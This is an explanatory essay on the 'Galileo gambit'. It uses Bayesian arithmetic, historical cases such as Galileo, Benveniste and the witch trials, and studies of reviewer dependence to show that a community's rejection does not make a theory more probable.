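# Why rejection by a community does not confirm a theory

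## What the argument says and the terms needed to judge it

The argument from rejection is the inference that a theory is more likely to be true because a community has rejected it. People use it wherever proposals such as theories, proofs, inventions or research plans are submitted for judgement. It is popularly called the "Galileo gambit", after the astronomer whom the Roman Inquisition condemned in 1633 for defending the view that the Earth moves. Few people state the argument that baldly. More often, an author disappointed by repeated rejections begins to count them as a good sign.

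In an invented example, a researcher with no university post spends three years on a theory and sends it to ten venues. Seven send form rejections, two never answer, and one editor replies in two sentences that the main equation gives the wrong result in a case that others have already measured. The researcher concludes that the field cannot face the truth.

Written out, her reasoning goes roughly like this:

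1. If a theory is true and important, the field will resist it.
2. The field has resisted this theory.
3. So this theory is true and important.

Logicians call this pattern affirming the consequent, and it is invalid. Everyone who wins the lottery has bought a ticket, but someone who buys a ticket has not necessarily won. The researcher overlooks that fields also resist false theories.

The opening premise is also doubtful, and Galileo's career provides a counterexample. He announced the moons of Jupiter in March 1610. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Galileo Galilei* (2005), Johannes Kepler praised the work, and the Jesuit astronomers of the Collegio Romano confirmed the results and held a banquet for him in 1611. The discovery was true and important, and the leading astronomers of Rome accepted it in about a year.

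### What a rejection is supposed to show

The researcher could mean several things by her conclusion, and they differ a lot in how much they ask anyone to believe.

She could mean that the rejections prove her theory, though hardly anyone means this. Finocchiaro (2015), in *The Argument Form "Appeal to Galileo"*, considers it unfair to attribute such reasoning to anyone, including astrologers and creationists.

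She could mean that the rejections make her theory more probable. This is the version worth arguing about, because a sensible person might hold it and because her conclusion depends on it, since the field can be failing to face the truth only if her theory is true. We can calculate whether a rejection can ever raise a theory's probability, and by how much. The answer depends on how the same field treats theories that are wrong.

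Or she could mean only that the rejections fail to refute her theory. That is correct, since ten editors can all be mistaken, and at least nine of hers offered no argument that could refute anything. But it does little to support her theory. A great many theories are unrefuted, most of which nobody has examined, and a rejection that doesn't refute a theory may still be some evidence against it.

The harmless claim is that her theory may be true despite the ten replies. It is easy to confuse this with a weak version of the argument that Finocchiaro does count as an error: almost everyone rejects a proposition, so it may be true. The word "so" wrongly treats the rejection as a reason to think the proposition may be true.

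In practice people switch between these claims. When challenged, the researcher will probably reply that rejection doesn't refute a theory, which nobody can deny. Soon afterwards she goes back to treating the rejections as evidence for her theory.

### Kinds of rejection, and why acceptance is not truth

"Rejection" here means any failure to gain acceptance, whether a reasoned refusal, a refusal without reasons or silence. The researcher has received all three kinds, and she mistakenly counts her ten rejections as ten votes against the truth of her theory.

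When a refusal comes with reasons, the author can check them. In 1651 the astronomer Giovanni Battista Riccioli worked through 126 arguments about whether the Earth moves, 49 in favour and 77 against. According to *126 Arguments Concerning the Motion of the Earth* (2011), he thought there were valid answers to all 49 and to most of the 77. He based his decision on a small group of objections that he believed nobody could answer, rather than on the number of arguments on each side. The most prominent of these objections concerned the stars. If the Earth circles the Sun, the stars should appear to shift slightly over the year, an effect called parallax. Nobody could detect this shift, so the stars would have to be extremely far away, and to look as large as they did from that distance, they would have to be enormous.

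Riccioli was wrong about the Earth, but he had written down his reasons, so others could find the mistake in them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the problem about sizes to a poor understanding of the telescope's optics. A reasoned rejection can be useful even when it is mistaken. The two sentences about the researcher's equation are a reasoned rejection, and she can look at the measurements.

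A refusal without reasons is much harder to interpret. In the late nineteenth century the Congregation of the Index, the Vatican body that kept the list of prohibited books, condemned an 1877 book by the priest Raffaello Caverni for its treatment of evolution, but published no grounds for the prohibition. *The Vatican and the Fallibility of Science* (Graney, 2024), drawing on the work of three historians, reports that an outsider could equally well have supposed that the Index objected to Caverni's criticism of the clerical world or to his rules for interpreting Scripture. The book's title did not mention evolution, and hardly anyone noticed the condemnation. If contemporaries could not tell what the Index had rejected in Caverni's book, the researcher cannot tell from seven form letters why her work was rejected. The reason may be a judgement on her theory, but it may equally be the work's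 length, subject or style, or a shortage of reviewers.

Silence is even worse evidence, because people guess at what it means. The same historians studied five other Catholic authors who had written on evolution and come to the Congregation's attention. The Congregation took no public action in those cases, yet theology textbooks taught generations of seminarians that the Holy See had acted against evolution in them. The meaning of that silence is disputed. Graney notes that the historian John Slattery thinks the private censure of authors amounted to a condemnation, at least for a time. Settling the question required archives that the Vatican opened to scholars only in 1998. The researcher has only two unanswered emails, and she can't be sure that anyone opened them.

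So of her ten replies, one has identifiable content about the theory, and it is unfavourable.

A community can also accept a false claim, so acceptance needs the same caution. In 1988 the immunologist Jacques Benveniste and twelve co-authors reported in *Nature* that an antibody solution still set off an allergic reaction in blood samples after 60 or even 120 successive tenfold dilutions. Finocchiaro calculates, as an illustration, that about 24 such dilutions leave a single molecule in a litre. The referees had been unfavourable over about two years of review, but the editor, John Maddox, published the paper with a printed reservation and on the understanding that a team he chose would inspect the laboratory afterwards. In July the team watched Benveniste's group reproduce the effect. The effect disappeared when the inspectors kept the people handling and reading the samples from knowing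 which dilution they had.

The argument from rejection seems to have played a part in getting the paper published. Maddox later wrote that, after one refusal, Benveniste had phoned to protest that *Nature* was suppressing one of the century's greatest discoveries. Maddox also wrote that he should have been more cautious. Marianne Doury, a French scholar of argumentation, thinks Maddox feared comparison with Galileo's inquisitors, and Finocchiaro finds this explanation plausible.

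### The appeal to Galileo

Doury studied transcripts of about thirty French television debates, broadcast between 1988 and 1993, on what she calls parasciences. These are subjects such as astrology, palmistry, parapsychology and homeopathy that claim scientific standing and that most scientists reject. She found that their defenders frequently compare themselves to Galileo and their critics to the Inquisition. In one exchange from June 1988, the astrologer Élisabeth Teissier told an astronomer that he reminded her of Lord Kelvin denying that people would ever fly. When he protested that the two things had nothing to do with each other, she replied, "And Galileo then?"

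Doury analyses the appeal as an argument from analogy, with Galileo's trial as the precedent. Its conclusion can be strong (accept the claim) or moderate (suspend judgement and let future research decide). One of Benveniste's defenders drew the moderate conclusion when he urged critics to examine the test tubes and not repeat the error of those who had refused to look through Galileo's telescope. This is more reasonable than asking for belief, and Maddox's team did go and look. Still, it goes further than the harmless claim that rejection doesn't refute a theory. The defender was asking other people to spend time and withhold a verdict because of a comparison, and anyone with a rejected theory could ask for the same.

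Finocchiaro accepts Doury's analysis but thinks the appeal is far more common than her debates suggest. Rick Perry, then governor of Texas, used it against climate science in a 2011 presidential debate: "Galileo got outvoted for a spell." Three years later a *Time* columnist used it against people who deny climate change. Scientists and philosophers have made the appeal too. In 1953 Einstein compared his own rejection of a privileged "inertial system" in physics with Galileo's rejection of a centre of the universe. Both ideas, he thought, introduce something that acts on real objects while nothing acts on it in return. In Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, one speaker likens the argument for a divine designer to the case for a moving Earth. Another shows that the comparison fails, because Galileo could point to the Moon and planets as other earths, whereas nobody has observed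 the origin of other universes.

Finocchiaro concludes that there is no point in condemning the appeal wholesale, and that each use is as good as its analogy. That seems right, but Einstein's example helps the researcher less than she might hope, because Einstein compared two arguments in physics without considering who had rejected whom. Finocchiaro separates appeals to Galileo's method from appeals to Galileo's trial, and he grants that the analogy is very weak if unpopularity is the only similarity.

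He also points out, in fairness to the astrologers, that they usually argue from more than their unpopularity. Doury lists their other claims, which are that critics are enemies of progress, that they have religious, financial or emotional motives, that they treat humble seekers with arrogance, and that the dissident has mastered orthodox science and moved beyond it out of loyalty to the truth. All of these claims are about the character of the people involved, not about whether the stars influence human affairs.

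The standard objection is therefore that Galileo had evidence as well as opponents. In Scientific American's *How Galileo Battled the Science Deniers of His Time*, the astrophysicist Mario Livio wrote that Galileo "was right because he was right". This means that Galileo had seen four moons circling Jupiter and phases of Venus that indicated it orbits the Sun, and that anyone with a good enough telescope could check. The researcher would need comparable observations of her own, and if she had them, she would no longer need the refusals to support her theory.

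Some people who raise this objection oversimplify the history. Steven Novella, in NeuroLogica Blog's *Galileo Syndrome and the Principle of Exclusion* (2012), sees no meaningful analogy between Galileo, whom the Church persecuted on grounds of authority, and people whose ideas scientists criticise on scientific grounds. Yet he adds that fellow astronomers also rejected Galileo's ideas, because they could not detect parallax. Galileo also argued badly at times. His favourite proof that the Earth moves came from the tides, but his primary mechanism produced one tidal cycle a day, while sailors could see two. He added a secondary effect to explain the difference and dismissed the Moon's influence as occult nonsense. Contemporaries were sceptical, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes the argument as a mistake. His critics were therefore right to doubt his account of the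 tides, even though they were wrong about the Earth. A narrower version of the objection is still hard to dispute: observation and argument made the case for a moving Earth, and Galileo's sentence in 1633 added no evidence for it.

### Terms for judging the argument

A *self-sealing argument* is built so that every possible outcome, including contrary evidence, counts in its favour. The University of Idaho course notes *Self-Sealing Arguments* (1999) explain the flaw using the idea of a crucial test, an observation that would favour one theory if it came out one way and a rival theory if it came out the other. A self-sealing argument allows no such test, so a sceptic never gets a reason to believe it. It resembles the sentence "I am here or I am not here", which is uninformative because it is always true.

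The notes describe several ways to seal an argument against objections. Its defender can make up an excuse to dismiss each objection, treat the objection as a sign that the objector isn't ready to understand, or quietly redefine a key word. The researcher would be redefining "understand" if she claimed that anyone who truly understood her theory would accept it, and then counted only people who accepted it as having truly understood it. A correct theory can look similar from outside because it also keeps surviving objections, but its defender can name a result that would have counted against it.

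An *auxiliary hypothesis* is an added assumption that connects a theory to an observation. Using one is legitimate. To explain why no one could detect stellar parallax, Copernicans had to assume that the stars were much farther away than astronomers had imagined. They were right, and astronomers have since observed parallax in the nearest stars. "The reviewers had a motive to refuse" is also an auxiliary hypothesis, because it connects a supposedly true theory to ten failures. It could be right, but judging it depends on whether anyone can check it without first assuming that the theory is true.

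A *base rate* is the share of proposals of a given kind that turn out to be right, or the share that gain acceptance. These shares can be very different, so it matters which one a speaker means. Carl Sagan's best-known reply to the Galileo gambit is a point about base rates. He wrote that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, but they also laughed at Bozo the Clown. The remark does not specify how many of the people laughed at are wrong for each one who is right. *The Galileo Gambit* (Richard, 2026) quotes it in connection with Didier Raoult, the French promoter of hydroxychloroquine.

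A *likelihood ratio* is the probability of an observation if a theory is true, divided by its probability if the theory is false. The researcher's observation is seven form rejections, two submissions that got no reply, and one short criticism. She has thought hard about how a timid field would treat a true theory from an outsider, but she hasn't considered how the same ten venues would have responded if her theory were wrong.

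## How much a rejection can change the probability of a theory

To work out how much her ten failures should change the probability of her theory, the researcher needs to estimate how often her field would reject a theory like hers if it were true, and how often if it were false. Bayes' rule uses those estimates to update the probability. It also implies a limit on how much a rejection can raise the theory's probability, however hostile the field is.

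### Bayes' rule in odds form

Let T stand for "the theory is true", F for "the theory is false" and R for "the field rejects it". P(T | R) means the probability of T given R. By definition, it equals the probability that T and R both hold, divided by the probability of R. The probability that both hold is P(T) × P(R | T), and the same goes for F, so:

P(T | R) = P(T) × P(R | T) ÷ P(R)

P(F | R) = P(F) × P(R | F) ÷ P(R)

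Dividing the first line by the second gets rid of P(R):

P(T | R) ÷ P(F | R) = [P(T) ÷ P(F)] × [P(R | T) ÷ P(R | F)]

The odds that something is true are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The last bracket is the likelihood ratio, so the new odds are the old odds multiplied by it.

Alan Turing relied on this rule to break ciphers. In a Second World War paper that stayed secret for decades, *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015), he called the likelihood ratio the "factor" and illustrated it with mortality figures that he admitted were probably wrong. In his example, one man in five dies of heart failure. Two thirds of those men die in bed, but only a quarter of other men do. Learning that a man died in bed therefore multiplies the odds of heart failure by 2/3 ÷ 1/4, or 8/3. The odds rise from 1:4 to 2:3, which is a probability of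 40%, so he probably died of something else, even though most men who die of heart failure die in bed.

A rejection therefore raises the probability of a theory only if the factor is above 1, which means that the field rejects a larger share of true theories than of false ones. Even if a field rejected 90% of all true theories, a rejection would still lower a theory's probability if the field rejected more than 90% of the false ones.

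### One proposal in a thousand

People have measured some of these rates, but invented ones show the arithmetic more clearly. Suppose that 1 proposal in 1,000 is right, and that the field rejects 90% of the right ones and 99% of the wrong ones. A million proposals would then divide up like this:

| | Right | Wrong | Chance that one of these is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field rejects | 900 | 989,010 | about 1 in 1,100 |
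| Field accepts | 100 | 9,990 | about 1 in 101 |
| All proposals | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Suppose a field has very poor judgment and rejects 90% of right proposals, along with 99% of wrong ones. A rejection still lowers the probability that a proposal is right, because it multiplies the odds by 0.90 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.91. An acceptance multiplies the odds by 0.10 ÷ 0.01, or 10.

The probabilities that a theory is right after rejection and after acceptance, weighted by how often each outcome occurs, must average to the original 0.1%. The field rejects about 98.99% of proposals, and 0.0909% of those are right. It accepts about 1.01%, and 0.991% of those are right. Right proposals that are rejected therefore make up 0.0900% of all proposals, and right proposals that are accepted make up 0.0100%, for a total of 0.1%.

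So the researcher can reasonably disregard a form letter, since it only lowers the probability of her theory from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,100. Anyone who tells her that one rejection refutes her theory is wrong. But she is also wrong to count the rejection in the theory's favor, because it makes the theory slightly less likely.

People seem to overreact to evidence this weak. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) gave 500 people a question with two equally likely answers and a signal pointing to one of them, and varied how reliable the signal was. When the signal was right less than 60% of the time, people changed their beliefs too much, and they treated the very weakest signals as about twice as strong as they were. When it was right more than about 64% of the time, they changed their beliefs too little. A factor of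 0.91 corresponds to a signal that is right 52% of the time, well inside the range where people overreact. Prices in sports-betting and stock-option markets showed a similar pattern, so the result probably isn't just due to the abstract task and small prizes. The experiment measured how much people changed their beliefs, so it doesn't explain why somebody would change them in the wrong direction. But it suggests that the researcher will give too much weight to the seven form letters and too little to the two sentences about her main equation.

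Those two sentences need a separate factor. Perhaps 1 in 20 true theories would draw the objection that the main equation contradicts a measurement, because the editor misread it or the measurement was faulty. Perhaps half of all false theories in her area would draw the same objection. The factor is then 0.05 ÷ 0.5, or a tenth. These figures are guesses, but with any sensible figures this one reply outweighs several of the others.

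### The most that a rejection can do

The researcher may object that 90% is too generous to the field, because she thinks it rejects every true theory from an outsider.

Even if we grant her that, P(R | T) is a probability and can't exceed 1. The likelihood ratio, the factor by which one rejection multiplies the odds on a theory, therefore can't exceed 1 ÷ P(R | F), where P(R | F) is the rate at which the field rejects false theories. In the example that rate is 99%, so the maximum is 1 ÷ 0.99, or about 1.01. A rejection would then raise the probability of her theory from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 990. All ten rejections, if they were independent, would raise it to about 1 in 904.

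To raise her theory's probability from 1 in 1,000 to even odds, she has to multiply its odds by 999. Each rejection multiplies them by 1 ÷ 0.99, or about 1.01, so she needs 688 independent rejections. If the theory had started at 1 in 10, she would still need 219. These figures assume that the community rejects every true theory, which is the assumption most favourable to her.

The maximum factor by which a rejection can multiply a theory's odds depends on how often the field rejects false theories, not on how often it rejects true ones. For a rejection to multiply the odds by 10, a field would have to reject every true theory and accept nine in ten false ones, and it is hard to think of a science like that. The common complaint that outsiders never get a hearing weakens the argument from rejection, because the maximum approaches 1 as the field comes closer to rejecting everything.

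The calculation treats all rejections alike, but there is one real exception, which is that an unusual response could be stronger evidence. Suppose an editor refuses a paper and a month later publishes its main result under his own name. Few false theories provoke that response, so the denominator is small and the factor could be large. But the researcher has received form letters and unanswered emails, and nearly every wrong theory gets the same response.

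### When reviewers agree for the same reason

As Turing spelled out, we can multiply factors together only if the pieces of evidence are independent of one another both when we know that the theory is true and when we know that it is false. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* uses the same two conditions to define completely independent opinions. We need both because competent people agree even without any contact. Two students who each answer correctly five times in six, for example, will give the same answer at least two thirds of the time.

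Suppose one reviewer rejects a paper and then a second does. The factor for the pair is the factor for the first rejection multiplied by this ratio:

P(second rejects | first rejects, T) ÷ P(second rejects | first rejects, F)

If the second reviewer copies the first, both probabilities are 1 and the ratio is 1, so the second rejection adds nothing. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, proved this for experts who endorse a claim, using the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The proof also applies to reviewers who reject a claim. The second rejection still adds nothing if the reviewer follows the first only 80% of the time, whether or not the theory is true, because the ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 1.

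*When experts disagree* (2006) argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that his formal argument needs an illegitimate assumption. Jennifer Lackey, whose objections Barnett tries to answer, points out that someone may copy an answer only after checking it, in which case the agreement is some evidence that the answer is right. Barnett seems right to reply that an observer couldn't then have been certain beforehand that the two would agree. On his account, a second opinion adds no evidence when we could have predicted it with certainty from the first. An editor who reads an earlier referee's report and then works through the equations herself might have overruled the referee, so her rejection is some further evidence against the theory.

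Barnett's test also applies to people who have never heard of each other. He imagines millions of people who tell a chick's sex from its strut, and one woman, Dawn, who uses its head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. The millions judge a particular chick male, and Dawn judges it female. The chick is equally likely to be male or female, because the millions have in effect made one judgement.

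Reviewers who learned from the same textbooks can resemble those millions, and dissidents can fairly complain about this. If ten astronomers in Riccioli's day had each objected that a moving Earth required absurdly large stars, they would all have been making the same mistake about telescopes. Reviewers of a single paper also read the same manuscript, so if it is muddled, all ten could reject a true theory for that reason. Lahno, in *Challenging the majority rule in matters of truth*, shows that a majority of equally competent, independent experts need not be authoritative when they all judge from the same source of evidence, even good evidence.

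Experiments suggest that rejections influence later ones. In *Prior and Prejudice*, Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020) had 133 novice reviewers assess 19 machine-learning papers, and told some of them that a similar venue had already rejected the paper. Those reviewers scored the papers 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.30). Most participants were master's students or junior doctoral students, so the figure may not hold for senior reviewers, and the effect can only occur where reviewers know a paper's history. Stelmakh and colleagues also describe an experiment in which faculty at American medical schools reviewed grant applications. The experimenters showed them randomly chosen scores that supposedly came from other reviewers. After seeing these, 47% changed their own scores, and all but one of about 185 changes were towards the scores they had seen.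 Grant panel members are expected to reach a consensus, though, so some of these reviewers may have been cooperating rather than changing their minds.

Language models may be adding another common source. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) compared the problems raised by reviewers of the same paper, and measured overlap as the share of the shorter list that also appeared on the other. At ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, the overlap rose from 12.0% in the reviews for 2026 to 21.3% in those for 2027. Overlap alone doesn't prove dependence, since two careful readers will both notice a glaring error. But among reviews of the same paper, two that a detector flagged as machine-written or machine-edited overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged ones, which is harder to attribute to the paper. The overlap also rose among unflagged reviews, however. And because the study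 counted shared criticisms, it doesn't show whether reviewers now reach the same verdict more often. Using different models might not restore much independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are individually accurate or come from the same developer.

Rejections change a theory's probability less when reviewers depend on one another's judgments, whether rejection counts against the theory or for it. In the million-proposal example, ten independent rejections would lower the probability from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,600. If nine reviewers copied the first, the ten rejections would lower it only to about 1 in 1,100, which helps the researcher. But if she insists that rejections count in her favour, the same copying means that her ten can raise the probability only to 1 in 990.

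A string of rejections can multiply the odds that a theory is true by at most 1 divided by the share of false theories that would receive the same string. If reviewers copy one another completely, a false theory that is rejected once will be rejected every time, so that share stays at 99% however long the string gets. In such a field, 688 rejections are as much evidence as one, and no number of them brings her to even odds. People who argue from rejection usually describe a field whose members unite against outsiders. If they are right, the reviewers' decisions depend on one another, and the rejections can't be added up as separate pieces of evidence.

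The same reasoning had far higher stakes in the witch trials, where some claimed that a woman must be guilty if many accused witches had named her. *A Skeptic Looks at Witch Hunting* (1631), an extract from a book against the trials by the German Jesuit Friedrich Spee, argues that women under torture had to name somebody, and if they were innocent they knew no witches. So they gave names that were already going round the village, that officials had leaked from earlier interrogations, or that the questioners suggested. Often the rumour about a woman had started with a denunciation, and the court then used the rumour to support further denunciations.

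### Years without acceptance

Authors sometimes treat a long wait for acceptance as a rejection, and point out that important ideas take decades to catch on. Some do, but the calculation for a long wait is the same as for any other rejection.

Suppose a theory has a 1% chance of being true. Each decade, the field accepts half of the true theories it has not yet accepted, and it never accepts a false one. After thirty years, one in eight true theories is still not accepted, along with all the false ones. The odds that the theory is true start at 1 to 99, and multiplying them by 1/8 gives 1 to 792. If the theory remains unaccepted, its probability falls from 1% to about 0.5% after ten years, 0.25% after twenty and 0.13% after thirty.

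This calculation leaves out true theories that the field never accepts. If the field never accepts one true theory in five and accepts the rest as quickly as before, 30% of true theories are still waiting after thirty years, and the probability is about 0.3%. That is more than twice the earlier result, but still under a third of the starting probability. As long as the field never accepts a false theory, waiting cannot count in a theory's favour, whatever the pattern of delay. Every false theory is still waiting, so the likelihood ratio equals the share of true theories still waiting, which cannot exceed 1. Waiting could favour a theory only if the field accepted false theories faster than true ones.

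However, time without acceptance counts against a theory only if people are examining it. If a manuscript sits unread in a drawer for thirty years, a true theory and a false one are equally likely to remain unaccepted, so the probability stays at 1%. The researcher's two unanswered emails may also have gone unread, in which case the lack of a reply doesn't change the probability either.

### Conservation of expected evidence

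The fact that the two rows of the table averaged back to 1 in 1,000 was no accident of the numbers. A theory is either true and rejected, or true and accepted. With A for "the field accepts it", that gives:

P(T) = P(T and R) + P(T and A)

P(T) = P(T | R) × P(R) + P(T | A) × P(A)

The right-hand side is the average of the two possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely each is. So the average later probability equals the current one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, named this rule in the essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. According to LessWrong's reference entry, mathematicians know it as the law of total expectation.

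If rejection would raise the probability of a theory, acceptance must lower it. Otherwise the average probability after the verdict would be higher than the probability before it. The rarer verdict must also change the probability by proportionally more. In the table, rejections are about 98 times as common as acceptances, and an acceptance raises the probability about 98 times as much as a rejection lowers it.

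This also applies to the version of the researcher's argument that suited her best, in which the field rejects every true theory. If that were so, an acceptance letter would prove her theory false. To gain a factor of 1.01 from each rejection, she has to agree to give up the theory at the first acceptance. She probably would not, since she would celebrate if an eleventh editor accepted the paper.

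Spee's account of the trials shows people ignoring the rule. If the accused woman, whom he calls Gaia, has led a bad life, that counts as evidence of witchcraft. A good life counts too, since witches try to appear virtuous. If she shows fear in prison, her conscience must be troubling her, and if she shows none, she must be a witch because witches boast of their innocence. If she answers all the charges well, the judges reason that she could not be so eloquent unless she were a witch. If people run when they hear that someone has denounced them, that proves their guilt, and if they stay, the devil is holding them there.

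Fear might be evidence of guilt, but then calm would have to be evidence of innocence, and the court counted both against her. The judges considered only how a witch would behave, much as the researcher considered only how a field would treat a true theory. Spee also considered how an innocent woman would behave. He wrote that she would naturally be afraid because she had heard about the torture, or calm because she knew that she was innocent. If innocent women are afraid or calm about as often as guilty ones, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and neither behaviour is evidence either way. As Yudkowsky points out, anyone following a single case would hear only one branch of each dilemma, which can sound reasonable on its own.

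Some philosophers reach a similar conclusion without using probabilities. In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum imagines a king who has heard an unreliable rumour that his jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to describe his conquests, truthfully if the rumour is true and with convincing lies if it is false. Even if every story is true, the king learns nothing about whether the rumour is true, because his order ensured that he could never hear evidence against it. Titelbaum argues that an inquiry that cannot undermine a conclusion cannot support it either, though he sets aside a few odd cases, such as people who know that they will forget part of their evidence.

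Salow argues in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments* that being selective does not get round this. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that people who want to believe in God could read books by believers and avoid books by atheists. Salow replies that such readers know their reading is one-sided, so they already expect each book to contain impressive facts for its own side. The book strengthens the case only if its facts are more impressive than they expected, and weakens it if they are less impressive. Similarly, an author who submits only to journals run by sympathisers will get more acceptances, but each one will be weaker evidence for her theory.

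### When a refusal does count in a theory's favour

A gatekeeper's rejection can still make a theory more probable. The likelihood ratio is above 1 whenever the gatekeeper rejects a larger share of true claims than of false ones, and some gatekeepers have both a reason and the means to do this.

Suppose a manufacturer controls which safety reports about its machines reach its customers. Its engineers hold the test data, so they can usually tell which reports are correct. They let most of the mistaken ones through because the firm can easily rebut those in public. If the firm blocks 80% of correct reports and 40% of mistaken ones, a refusal multiplies the odds that a report is correct by a factor of 2. A report that had a 10% chance of being correct now has a chance of about 18%. The refusal is evidence for the report, as the argument from rejection requires, but it is weak evidence, and most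 blocked reports are still wrong.

The example depends on the firm knowing which reports are correct. A body that dislikes certain claims will block them whether they are true or false, so its refusal shows only that it disliked the claim. For the ten editors' rejections to support the researcher's theory in the same way as the manufacturer's, the editors would have to have recognised that the theory was right and been more likely to reject it for that reason, which an editor who never opened her email could not have done.

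We also need evidence of the selectivity itself, and suggestive figures can mislead. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. Companies may have withheld unfavourable results. If we knew that they withheld nine unfavourable studies in ten and only one favourable study in ten, an unpublished company study would very probably be unfavourable. But companies may also have paid mainly for trials of drugs that already looked promising, or the researchers they funded may have interpreted similar data more favourably. The gap in published conclusions doesn't show which of these happened.

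Spee had more direct evidence, because he described what the judges did. He wrote that they took particular care to keep calm and learned priests away from the prisoners, for fear that someone would bring their innocence to light. The lack of testimony in a prisoner's favour is then no longer evidence against her, since the court would have prevented such testimony whether she was guilty or innocent. But Spee presents the exclusion as normal practice, so we can treat it as evidence that a particular woman was innocent only if we also know that the judges shut the priests out more often when the prisoner was innocent than when they honestly believed her guilty.

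That kind of knowledge has to come from cases where someone has independently established the truth, or from records of why the gatekeepers acted as they did. The researcher can't get it from her ten replies, because they are examples of editors blocking a true theory only if her theory is true.

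## Explaining each rejection by suppression or misunderstanding

The researcher's ten replies can't show that her field suppresses true theories, but she can still assume that it does. Suppose an eleventh venue rejects her paper with a form letter. She had expected a fair editor to see the merits of her theory, and the rejection conflicts with that expectation. She then removes the conflict by supposing that the editor had a motive to refuse or didn't follow the argument.

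So far she has done nothing wrong. Sometimes editors have bad motives or reviewers misread papers, and an author has to explain a rejection somehow.

She then counts the letter as another case of suppression, reasons that nobody would bother to suppress an unimportant idea, and becomes more confident in her theory. A twelfth letter would have the same effect. Her mistake is to take evidence that seemed to count against the theory, add an auxiliary hypothesis to account for it, and then treat the same evidence as support for both the hypothesis and the theory.

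Explaining a rejection by suppression or misunderstanding can cancel it as evidence against a theory, but normally can't turn it into evidence for the theory. If the researcher obtained a memo in which the editor told his staff to refuse everything from authors without a university post, it would show that a false theory from her would have met the same refusal. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, and the rejection letter would leave the probability of her theory unchanged. The same goes for misunderstanding, since a reviewer who got lost on page two would probably have got lost there if the theory had been wrong. The researcher has no such memo, and no evidence that her editors are like the manufacturer with the safety reports.

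### Why a theory can always be saved

The philosopher Karl Popper criticised theories that no observation could refute. Boudry (2011), in *Here be Dragons*, summarises his view that scientists should take bold risks and that a theory is scientific only to the extent that evidence could refute it. Popper regarded protecting a theory from refutation as the mark of pseudoscience. He was harder on Freud than on Marx. He thought Marx's original theory made predictions and had some scientific merit, and became pseudoscience only when some of its defenders kept revising it to escape refutation.

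The researcher's theory seems to pass this test. Her main equation gives a definite result in a case that others have measured, so an observation could refute it, and perhaps one already has. But nothing could refute her belief about the editors, because she has an explanation ready for every rejection letter. Popper's complaint applies to this belief, and it is unfair to call the whole theory unfalsifiable because of how she defends it.

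Most philosophers have given up the simple version of Popper's test, largely because of a problem named after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine. A theory on its own rarely predicts anything. The researcher's equation conflicts with the measurement only if the instruments worked, the experimenters recorded the data correctly and the editor put the right values into the equation. If the prediction fails, she can infer that the equation or one of these assumptions is false, but not which. She can always keep the equation and give up one of the assumptions.

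Gershman (2018) asks how we can tell good theories from bad ones if people can rescue any theory by changing an auxiliary hypothesis. The history of science doesn't supply a simple rule. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus strayed from the path predicted by Newton's theory of gravitation. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams kept Newton's theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune. Later in the century, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley reported experiments that seemed to contradict the theory that light travels through a medium called the ether. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz tried to save the ether by proposing that it had electrical effects of just the right size to explain the results. Their rescue failed, although they were excellent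 physicists doing much the same thing as Le Verrier and Adams.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos accepted that all scientists protect their central claims when predictions fail. He called these claims the "hard core" of a research programme, and the auxiliary hypotheses that scientists adjust instead its "protective belt". He considered a programme healthy if the adjustments lead to new discoveries, such as a planet, and degenerating if they only protect the core. But as Poth and Dolega point out in *Bayesian Belief Protection* (2022), he did not give clear criteria for when to abandon a degenerating programme.

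If every theory can be rescued, being rescuable is not a flaw in the researcher's theory. But each rescue involves some loss of probability, and we can calculate the loss when she blames the editors.

### What it costs to blame the reviewers

Suppose that the researcher's theory has a 1% chance of being true, and that if it is true there is a 5% chance that the field will suppress it. A suppressed theory is certain to meet rejection. The field rejects half of the true theories that it doesn't suppress, and 99% of false theories for whatever reason. A million theories like hers would divide up like this:

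| | All theories | Field rejects | Field accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and suppressed | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| True and not suppressed | 9,500 | 4,750 | 4,750 |
| False | 990,000 | 980,100 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 985,350 | 14,650 |

The field rejects 5,250 true theories, including 500 that it suppresses. So if her theory is true, a rejection raises the probability that the field suppressed it from 5% to 9.5%. But those 5,250 are only 0.53% of all the theories the field rejects, so the rejection also lowers the probability that her theory is true from 1% to 0.53%.

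The letter has therefore almost doubled the probability of suppression, given that the theory is true, and almost halved the probability that the theory is true. Rejection can feel like confirmation because the researcher takes the truth of her theory for granted and so considers only the first two rows of the table. Within those rows, she is right to suspect suppression more than before. But she leaves out the row containing the 980,100 false theories that got the same letter.

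The letter does slightly confirm her whole story, that the theory is true and the field is suppressing it. The story's probability rises from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,971, because rejection was certain if the story was true, while the field accepts some theories of other kinds. The theory itself becomes less probable overall, because the letter rules out 4,750 cases in which it was true and the field accepted it. An author who no longer believes that editors can be fair won't notice that those cases are gone, so she sees the small gain and overlooks the loss.

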